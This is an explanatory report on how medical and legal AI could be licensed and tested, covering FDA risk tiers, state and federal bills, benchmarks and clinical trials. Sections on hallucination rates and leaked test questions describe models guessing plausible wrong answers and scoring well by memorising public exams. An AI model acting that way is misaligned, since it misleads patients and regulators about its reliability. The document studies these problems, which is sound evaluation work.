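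The paper sorts AI functions by risk, based on how independently they act and how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. The least independent functions give information, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease, without directing the user. In order of increasing independence, the others tell the user what to do, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone.

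Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy involves little risk and little autonomy. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to change an insulin dose, carries much more risk, even though the software still only gives advice. A system that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would carry less risk than one that ordered clot-dissolving drugs on its own for a stroke.

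Companies couldn't lower a product's rating with a disclaimer. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that tells a patient what to do doesn't make it less directive. The agency would also look at whole conversations, in case they drift from information into instructions. It is considering whether to treat tools for patients as riskier than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to spot an error.

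The manufacturer would then test the product on up to ten benchmark elements, depending on its use and risk. The examples in the second column are for a medication app used by the dizzy woman with the heart drug, and do not come from the paper.

| Element | What a test could check |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Does the app send her to hospital if she has fainted, without sending everyone who feels light-headed? |
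| Staying within its scope | Does it refuse to change her dose even if she begs, while still answering harmless questions? |
| Knowing its limits | Does it admit that it can't be sure the drug is causing the dizziness? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does it know that stopping suddenly is dangerous? |
| Gathering information | Does it ask what other drugs she takes before suggesting a cause? |
| Calculation | Can it work out how poor kidney function affects the dose? |
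| Communication | Can she understand the reply and follow it? |
| Consistency | Does she get the same advice if she words the question differently? |
| Fairness across groups | Is the advice as good for someone who writes poor English? |
| Safe action | If it can contact the pharmacy, does it check with a person before cancelling a prescription? |

The methods and pass marks would have to be fixed in advance, and the graders independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer. A grader could be an AI model if it met the same condition. The FDA is also considering whether outside organisations could run the tests and look after the questions, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary. A common examination would let reviewers compare products, which they can't easily do if every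 company writes its own.

Since benchmarks may miss problems that arise in real use, the paper describes five ways to confirm performance in clinical settings, in order of increasing rigour. The manufacturer of the medication app could run it on old patient records. It could run the app alongside normal care and record the answers without showing them to anybody, which the agency calls shadow deployment. It could hire actors to play dizzy patients, or ask clinicians to judge the app's work on real cases. The most rigorous option is a study that follows patients from the start, perhaps with random assignment, though not every product would need one.

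Because many questions have no single right answer, the paper suggests comparing the app with either a panel's consensus or the median clinician. If the median clinician gives dangerous advice in 4 of 1,000 cases, the panel in 1, and the app in 3, the app passes when compared with the median clinician but fails when compared with the panel. The median clinician is the more sensible comparison if patients would otherwise see an ordinary clinician. That choice is harder to defend if the app would replace a specialist or if its errors would mostly affect one group of patients.

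At least one product with a language model has gone through ordinary device review. Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the treatment and a clinician supervises. MedTech Dive found no regulated generative AI on the market, but the two sources may be using different definitions.

### More monitoring in exchange for less proof

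The paper's most contentious idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product if the manufacturer monitored it more closely after release. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance.

Innolitics has campaigned for this trade since 2024 and sells related services. It argues that a study done months before release covers only one version and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues after updates and can catch failures that nobody predicted.

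But monitoring can be slow to find rare mistakes. Suppose a product has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 5,000, or 200 times a month. Clinicians who reviewed 1,000 random conversations a month would find a dangerous answer about once every five months. By then, about 1,000 people would have received one. Testing the product on 100,000 realistic questions before launch would have turned up about 20 dangerous answers. Monitoring therefore looks like a better substitute for slow clinical studies than for benchmarks, which are cheap to run before launch.

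In practice, the FDA may not let data collected after release fill gaps in the earlier evidence. Lenz notes that its device centre has offered this in guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to do it. The proposed monitoring may also need new legal powers, whereas the proposed tests before release seem to fit existing ones.

Updates are also a problem because the manufacturer may not control them. The medication app's answers could change overnight if another company updated the underlying model, even if the manufacturer changed nothing. The agency asks how manufacturers should detect such changes. A contract could require notice of changes or keep the app on a fixed version, and the manufacturer could rerun its tests every night.

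For planned changes, the paper considers options ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own records to advance permission from the FDA. The manufacturer might also agree on a change plan with the agency before release, setting out the expected updates and how it would test them. The manufacturer could then fix a dangerous dosing error quickly, if the plan covered that kind of fix.

### The Cicero Institute's model bill

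The Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of AI, has drafted a bill for states to adopt. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* promotes it as an "Anti-California" strategy that would attract companies by licensing AI instead of prohibiting it. The bill's full text, Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, uses an earlier name. The bill would license the company that runs an AI service, which would become a new type of health care provider.

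Whether the company needs a licence depends on what the AI does and on the patient's condition. The bill rates the AI's independence from L1 to L3.

| What the AI does | Preventive care | Chronic or non-critical conditions | Critical or time-sensitive conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives information | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Suggests options | No licence | No licence | L1 |
| Acts under supervision | No licence, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L2 | L2 |
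| Acts alone | L3 | L3 | L3 |

Companies that don't need a licence can still get an L0 licence, mainly so that they can bill for their services, which makes it effectively a certification. Each licence also belongs to a class. Class A covers clinical services that don't rely on FDA approval, Class B covers products the FDA has already authorised, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring without diagnosis.

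The bill would not require a licence for most answers from general assistants. If an assistant suggested options to the woman with the heart drug, it would probably be advising on a chronic condition, which requires no licence. If she had also fainted, the condition might count as time-sensitive. Even then, the company would need an L1 licence only if the assistant was meant to replace a professional's judgement or users reasonably relied on it that way. The bill would mainly let companies do more, since L2 and L3 systems could order tests and prescribe most drugs.

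A new board would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and another 90 to decide on it, or 120 if it needed a full ethics review. Applicants would need malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and a plan for transferring patients' records if they closed. L2 and L3 applicants would also need a medical director.

Every new company would start with a provisional licence for up to two years. The board could limit the service to certain counties or numbers of patients, or require doctors to review its first cases. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its AI was at least as safe and accurate as a reasonably careful human in the same specialty.

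Two provisions could let a poor system reach patients. If the board missed its deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days, once an official swore that it met the minimum requirements. An understaffed board could thus let a system start work without judging it. The limits on where and how widely a system could be used also wouldn't apply to patients with severe illness or poor access to care, if a doctor referred them or confirmed their need. Those patients may have the most to gain, but in the veterans' emergency departments, nurse practitioners fell furthest behind doctors on complex cases.

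The bill includes safeguards against capture by doctors. Only one of the board's eleven seats is reserved for a doctor, and no other licensing board could restrict a licensed service. Any new rule that materially limited what AI may do would need votes from eight of the eleven members, a two-thirds majority. Four seats go to experts in fields such as health technology, AI and patient safety, so those four could block any such rule. If AI companies influenced those appointments, they could capture the board instead.

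Some provisions go beyond competence. An examination wouldn't protect patients from an AI that could identify the right drug but had been set up to sell a different one. Under these provisions, a licensed service couldn't show advertisements during a consultation and would have to disclose any financial link to a pharmacy it recommended.

A national bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), deals only with prescribing. Bressman and colleagues describe it as letting AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. The bill would add AI to the practitioners who may prescribe under federal drug law, if the state has authorised the system to prescribe the drug and the FDA has authorised the system. It contains no test of its own. A Class B service under the Cicero bill might satisfy both conditions, but a Class A service would lack the FDA's authorisation.

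### Who tests, who supervises and who pays

| Proposal | Who tests | What they test | Who supervises use | Who is liable | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | A new federal board, or the FDA | Skills, then a supervised pilot | Hospitals and boards | Clinician and hospital for high-risk work, developer for more independent low-risk work | Tests repeated every year |
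| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | A new federal office | Medical exams, then reviewed cases | The clinic, with monitoring by the licensing office | The clinic carries much of the responsibility | Monitoring, with renewal every one or two years |
| FDA discussion paper | Manufacturer, perhaps with outside testers | Up to ten elements, then clinical confirmation | Manufacturer, with other roles undecided | No rule proposed | Anything from an internal record to advance permission |
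| Cicero Institute bill | A state board, using the company's data | Results compared with a careful human's | The board, plus a clinician at L2 | The licensed company, with a cap on some damages in the provisional period | A stored copy of each version and yearly reports |
| H.R. 238 | The FDA and the state | Whatever they already require | Left to the state | No rule proposed | Existing device rules |

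Yearly tests don't suit products that change every few weeks. The copies stored under the Cicero bill would let investigators rerun the exact version that treated a patient, which would help after an injury but wouldn't prevent it. The FDA's change plans come closest to dealing with the problem before an injury occurs.

None of these proposals would clearly stop a general assistant from answering the woman's question. The FDA paper leaves open which functions count as devices, the Cicero bill exempts most advice, and the two academic designs are for AI that works in clinics and hospitals. The proposals would mostly let AI do more under supervision, so they would limit access to advice less than a ban would, but they would also prevent less of whatever harm general assistants do.

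### Objections from business and doctors

The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales of risk but objects to the word "competency". The business group would rather have each product tested on defined tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, because a general label could imply that the software has human-like ability.

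This is a sensible warning about marketing, and the ten benchmark elements already consist largely of such tasks. But a list of tasks can't cover everything patients may type into an open-ended product. The product also needs to detect questions it wasn't built for, which is a more general skill.

The Chamber also worries about sharp boundaries between risk levels. Suppose "see a doctor soon" counts as information, while "see a doctor today" counts as a direction and requires an expensive study. Companies would have a reason to choose the vaguer wording even for patients who should go today. Requirements that rise gradually with risk would reduce this incentive, though companies would find it harder to predict what evidence they would need.

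The Chamber argues that the FDA should not presume a tool is riskier just because its user is a patient. A tool that prepares notes for the next appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a dose immediately. This is true because a doctor will see the notes. People who ask a general assistant for advice at home, however, often have nobody to check the answer.

Lenz raises a more basic difficulty. Manufacturers are supposed to derive their pass marks from a specification of what the product should do, but the paper doesn't explain how to write one for software that gives varying outputs and may keep changing. A regulator could choose a median-clinician standard and still not know which of a clinician's many duties to measure.

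The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the idea of a medical licence for AI in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. Its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. AMA members have an obvious interest in that distinction, though that doesn't make it wrong. The AMA does support risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. A licence could lead patients to trust AI as they would a doctor, even if the AI had proved itself on only a few tasks. The Cicero bill partly addresses this by licensing a company instead of the software and requiring patients to acknowledge that no human routinely oversees an L3 service.

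### Licensing and sheltering legal AI

Utah's legal sandbox already includes something like an AI licence for law. At its high level, software may work with little or no involvement by a lawyer. The checks at that level resemble the stages in the proposals for licensing medical AI, but no company has offered a service there.

Texas protects legal software without testing it. In 1999 a federal judge banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people prepare legal documents, as unauthorized practice of law. The legislature responded by amending section 81.101 of the Texas Government Code, so that the definition of legal practice now excludes software that clearly states it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. A company can meet that condition with one sentence, which would not be enough in medicine under the approach in the FDA's paper. The rule keeps help available, but the notice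 does not help a tenant who misses a deadline because of a program's mistake. The rule also predates chatbots, and a court might not apply it to a system that advises one person on their own case.

Lovén suggests a credential whose holder is strictly liable for any AI output they sign, which would give that tenant someone to claim compensation from. But the holder would have to either check each answer carefully or charge enough to cover the mistakes, and most tenants facing eviction could not afford the fee in either case.

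South Carolina's training for eviction volunteers could be the model for a cheaper test. A court could give an AI system the volunteers' final examination, limit the system to the same tasks and require the same referrals. This test would be much closer to the job than a bar exam is. However, a system that passed in South Carolina would need another test for Georgia, where the deadlines and defences differ. The right treatment for a bladder infection, by contrast, is much the same in both states. Because state supreme courts regulate the practice of law, a single federal certificate like the one Bergman wants for medicine would also be harder to create for legal advice.

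## Whether exams and benchmarks show that an AI system is safe to use

Most of the proposals for medical AI begin with a test, but a test protects people only if dangerous systems fail it and safe ones pass.

### Exams that the leading models have outgrown

MedQA, a popular test of AI models' medical knowledge, uses multiple-choice questions from doctors' licensing exams. A score of roughly 60% is a pass. In September 2026, Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, became the first to score 100%, according to Bruce's *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026). In law, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023, and companies have since released several generations of stronger models.

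Researchers call a test saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum. A saturated exam can still keep out a weak system, such as a small, outdated model behind a professional-looking health website. But it can't show which of the leading assistants, the ones most people use, is safer. All of them would probably meet the pass mark in the JAMA proposal, which is the median score of recent human candidates.

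A good exam score is weaker evidence of skill in an AI system than in a person. A doctor who passes has learned to question patients during years of medical school, so the score is a sign of skills that the exam doesn't measure. An AI system can have the medical knowledge without those skills. Exam questions also list the patient's age, symptoms and test results, while a woman taking a heart drug might tell an assistant only that she feels dizzy.

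### Realistic conversations and legal tasks

OpenAI's HealthBench is closer to what users ask. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a member of the public or a clinician, and 262 doctors wrote the scoring criteria, according to the abstract on LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus* page. On the whole test, OpenAI reports scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and 59.8 for o3, released about a year later.

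One part of HealthBench uses only criteria that at least two doctors endorsed. GPT-4o already scored 88.7 on it, and GPT-5.5 Instant has since scored 94.7. A legal pass mark would naturally be based on criteria that doctors agree on, but these criteria barely distinguish an old model from a much better one.

A harder successor, HealthBench Professional, consists of clinicians' tasks. In about a third of them, doctors were trying to make the model fail. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who created it, also had doctors in the relevant specialty answer every task, with unlimited time and access to the web. According to Wizwand's leaderboard, *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, the doctors scored 43.7 and ChatGPT for Clinicians, an OpenAI product, scored 59. By late May 2026 another system had reached 62.7.

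AI systems beat doctors on this test, but OpenAI designed the test and sells the product. The leaderboard also lists an OpenAI model as the grader of the doctors' answers, and that model might favour the thorough style such models write in. A score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were dangerous, since an answer can lose points for leaving out something minor.

Legal tests leave AI models more room to improve. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. Each task gives an AI system a set of files and requires a piece of legal work, which must meet every criterion to pass. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), who work at Harvey, found that leading models were far from the maximum score. When Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, first ran its own version, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 14.2% of the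 tasks.

That sounds worse than it is, because a system that meets each of 20 independent criteria 91% of the time will meet all 20 only about 15% of the time. Lawyers would object to a missing clause, but most of the work could still be usable. A newer version of the test gives no credit for any task in which the system invented something important. On that version, Artificial Analysis found that the best systems averaged about three such inventions per 100 tasks. The tasks are work for law firms, though, so the results are little evidence of whether a general assistant will tell a tenant to request a hearing.

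A single score can also hide what matters for safety. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* combines several tests and weights each ability by how often health workers' tasks call for it. This makes sense for a hospital buying software, but for a licence, recognising a rare emergency should probably count for far more than it would under this weighting.

High scores on general tests don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models some of the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

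### What happened when the public used the models

The best evidence that a good test score can mislead comes from an Oxford experiment reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home. One scenario was a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants rated what they would do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

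Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three AI models or to a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each group produced 600 responses.

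The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without any human user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
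| User picks the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People with an AI model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. Over the whole study, about 43% of those answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. People with a model were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the AI users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also about 1.6 times as likely to name one of the more serious conditions. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

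The table shows two places where information got lost. When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases, but in conversations with users they mentioned one in only about 69. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

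Users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users wrote down, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random.

The models made mistakes too. In two of the sampled conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In another, a model gave a user in Britain part of an American phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency line. In the most worrying case, two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model correctly told one to get emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

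Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They found 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and compared the models' scores with the users' results. The two were largely unrelated, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Replacing the users with AI models that played patients didn't work much better. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's.

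The experiment is limited because participants were paid £2.25 to act out a problem they didn't have. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic. Bad communication also explains only part of the failure, because the models gave the wrong course of action 44% of the time when tested alone.

The age of the models is the bigger limitation, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. GPT-4o's HealthBench score was little more than half of o3's, and current models are much stronger than o3. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people using those models would also do better. I can't fairly guess the answer, but a regulator would learn far more from repeating the study with current models than from another exam score.

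The comparison with the control group matters most for deciding whether to restrict access. People who searched the web instead of using these models chose what to do about as well, so on this evidence a ban would have made little difference to users, for better or worse. The Oxford Internet Institute, where several of the researchers work, compares such testing to clinical trials of new medicines and calls for tests with diverse, real users. A test of this kind is affordable. Paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost under £3,000, though the doctors' time and the research staff would have cost more.

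### Right once or right every time

Most benchmarks test a model on each question once, or give credit if any of several attempts is right. They therefore measure the best a model can do. A patient has more reason to care about the standard it meets every time, however the question is worded.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's floor, meaning how well it performs consistently, with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four that vary the wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated runs and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter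 measure, at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the ceiling, or best performance, and the floor ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Much of the drop occurs because each additional answer is another chance for an error. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will give four right answers in a row about 89% of the time and ten in a row about 74% of the time. A person who asks it one question a week would probably get a wrong answer within six months.

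These rates don't carry over to medicine, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and errors in visual perception matter less for a typed question about a pill than for a photo of the pill bottle or of an eviction notice. But a regulator could use the method to test whether a system gives the same safe answer to a question about chest pain in twenty wordings.

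*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates two checks that such a test would need. The first repeats the same prompt and measures how much the model's choices vary. The second changes details that shouldn't affect those choices. The case of the two Oxford users with nearly identical headaches would have exposed a failure on the second check, or perhaps the first, since even the same prompt can produce different answers.

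### Guessing and admitting ignorance

When an assistant doesn't know a drug dose, it can say so or make one up. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions on many subjects. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model guesses at, among those it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

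A model can have a high rate without getting half of its answers wrong. The table converts three of the October results into answers per 100 questions. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 follow from its overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65 | About 17 | About 17 |

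A regulator's choice of model should depend on how bad a wrong answer is. An exam that counts only right answers would put Opus first. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, Carbon comes first with a score of 54. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, which seems plausible for drug doses, Argon scores slightly higher than Carbon, and Opus scores below zero.

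These questions are deliberately hard, so all three models would make far fewer errors on everyday medical questions. The differences between the models are still large enough to matter, and a standard multiple-choice licensing exam would hide them because candidates lose nothing by guessing. But a regulator could also go too far the other way and reward models for not answering. Argon declined half the questions, and an assistant that did the same with worried patients would leave many of them without help.

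Users may not notice when an AI system guesses wrong. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes a study by Zhou and colleagues, who found that models trained to follow instructions were right more often, but also declined to answer less often and gave plausible wrong answers more often. People overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions, where they most needed help.

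### Leaked questions, updates and finished products

A model may have seen the questions in training. MedQA has been public for years, so a model could get a perfect score partly by remembering the answers, much as some of California's building contractors passed by studying old exam papers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to tests with hidden questions in its general index, to prevent gaming, and dropped a well-known science test on which models already scored about as high as they could. By late October, tests with private questions or hidden answers made up 60% of the index, according to Artificial Analysis. A licensing body would need a similar supply of secret questions and would have to keep replacing them. Outsiders can't check whether hidden questions are fair.

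An update can make a system better on average but worse at something specific. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the general index but 14 points lower on a test of questions about software code, because it more often left out key facts. Similarly, Carbon beat Argon overall but guessed more. A health app that switched to such a model might drop a warning that its old version included. Published test results can also change, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, so a regulator would need to keep its own records.

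The test also has to cover the product people will use, because instructions, search tools and the interface all affect the answers. On HealthBench Professional, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59, while GPT-5.4, its underlying model, scored 48.1 on its own. That gap is more than twice the gap between GPT-5.4 alone and the doctors. The testing software also affects scores. Vals AI, another testing firm, runs a modified version of Harvey's legal benchmark and warns that its results aren't comparable with those of Artificial Analysis. A pass mark would therefore mean little unless the law also specified the exact setup.

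### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a regulator tests a system on 250 realistic cases and finds no serious errors. The system could still make a serious error in about 1.2% of conversations, or one in 83, because a system with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 250 cases. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate at roughly 3/n after n cases without an error.

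| Cases with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Serious errors per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A small test is also bad at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose one serious error in 1,000 cases is acceptable and one in 200 is not. If a single error in 250 cases means failure, the acceptable system fails 22% of the time and the unacceptable one passes 29% of the time. A company could reapply until its system passed. With 10,000 cases, the two systems would make about 10 and 50 errors on average, so a limit of 25 errors would almost always pass the first and fail the second.

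The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble real use. The Oxford experiment produced 600 conversations per model but covered only ten medical problems, so it could not show how the models would do on other problems. The rule also assumes that the graders catch every error. If they miss half the errors, the limit doubles, and an error rate of 2.4% is still plausible after 250 cases in which they found none.

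Careful grading is expensive. If a doctor needs five minutes per case, grading 10,000 cases takes more than 800 hours. An AI grader would be much cheaper, but somebody would first have to check it against doctors' judgements. Doctors also differ in how strictly they grade. In one set of British clinical exams, these differences changed about one pass or fail result in 25, according to research cited in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026). A regulator could have two doctors independently grade the same few hundred answers, and accept an AI grader only if it disagreed with them no more than they disagreed with each other.

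## Trials of AI in medical and legal work, with and without a professional

To learn whether AI helps patients recover or tenants keep their homes, researchers have to use it in real work and compare the results with what happens without it, because tests on prepared questions don't measure those outcomes. Medical researchers ran several such trials in 2025 and 2026. In nearly all of them, a professional still made the decisions, so the trials show more about AI as an assistant than as a substitute.

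### AI advice to clinicians in Kenya

The largest studies took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a fourth year under supervision, and then treat patients on their own. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while the officer types up the visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for advice that the officer may skip, and a red alert that the officer must read before going on but need not follow.

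Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits from early 2025, when Penda had given the tool to a random half of its clinicians. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which had involved AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer for every 14 visits.

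But the doctors rated clinicians' notes, which AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more fully, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

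A second trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used patients' outcomes as its main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

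Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. At one clinic, control clinicians saw 585 of the trial's patients and clinicians with AI saw 90.

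The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimated the effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, which makes a large benefit unlikely. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Deaths and hospital stays were rarer still, affecting 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group. Detecting a modest difference in those would take more than 100,000 patients.

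The notes improved again, and reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Several factors may explain why this didn't lead to measurably fewer failures. Most of the patients had infections or fevers, many of which clear up whatever the clinician does. Penda already audited its care closely. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some control clinicians may have already picked up better habits from using the tool.

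An average can also hide a rare but large benefit. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with the discovery. A specialist confirmed a heart problem, and the child may need surgery. The tool costs about four cents per patient to run, so it wouldn't need to find many such children to be worthwhile.

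### Chatbots that talk to patients before a doctor does

Google's AMIE, a chatbot that questions patients and suggests diagnoses, first performed well in tests with actors playing patients. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that in 159 simulated consultations, AMIE recommended appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care doctors. Unlike actors who have learned a script, real patients may leave things out or have worries they haven't mentioned.

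*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 100 real patients to use the AI, called AMIE. All had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before seeing a doctor or nurse practitioner. Another doctor watched the whole chat over a video call and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger.

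The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat, but they stepped in with remarks three times: to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be about 3%. The study had no control group, and it excluded emergencies, mental health complaints, known pregnancies and people who could only use a phone.

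During the chat, two patients turned out to belong to those excluded groups. One wanted to discuss a concern related to pregnancy and the other a concern related to mental health, though the clinic's records gave different reasons for their visits. Such patients would also reach an AI system with a narrow licence, even if a clinic screened them first.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Doctors who didn't know the source rated its diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as those of the patients' own clinicians. The clinicians' plans were more practical and better value for money. However, the clinicians had some help from AMIE, because they received its transcript before the visit, and they could also examine the patient. Many of the researchers work for Google. The company switched AMIE to a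 faster model halfway through the study because the first was too slow.

A much larger trial in China tested whether patients needed staff help to use a chatbot. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 hospital patients to use the chatbot PreA alone, use it with staff support, or go straight to the specialist. PreA took a history in about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report for the specialist.

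| | PreA alone | PreA with staff support | No PreA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 691 | 689 | 689 |
| Average consultation with the specialist | 3.14 minutes | 3.17 minutes | 4.41 minutes |

Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the specialist, and staff support again made no measurable difference. Specialists rated PreA's reports far above the usual ones, but the usual ones gave only the patient's age and sex. Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can operate autonomously, but every patient saw a specialist straight afterwards. The trial therefore supports using PreA without staff support, but provides little evidence about whether it can be used without a doctor. It measured time and satisfaction, and shorter consultations aren't necessarily better for patients.

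### Therapy chatbots

Therapy is where researchers have come closest to testing AI as the treatment itself. A randomised trial tested Dartmouth's Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got the chatbot and the rest went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that, among users of the chatbot, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those with depression and 31% in those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in those at high risk of an eating disorder.

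Those figures compare users before and after treatment, and some would have improved anyway. Still, all three groups improved more than the people on the waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison for judging whether Therabot matches a therapist, but a fair one for people who can't find a therapist. Almost three quarters of Therabot's users were getting no other treatment.

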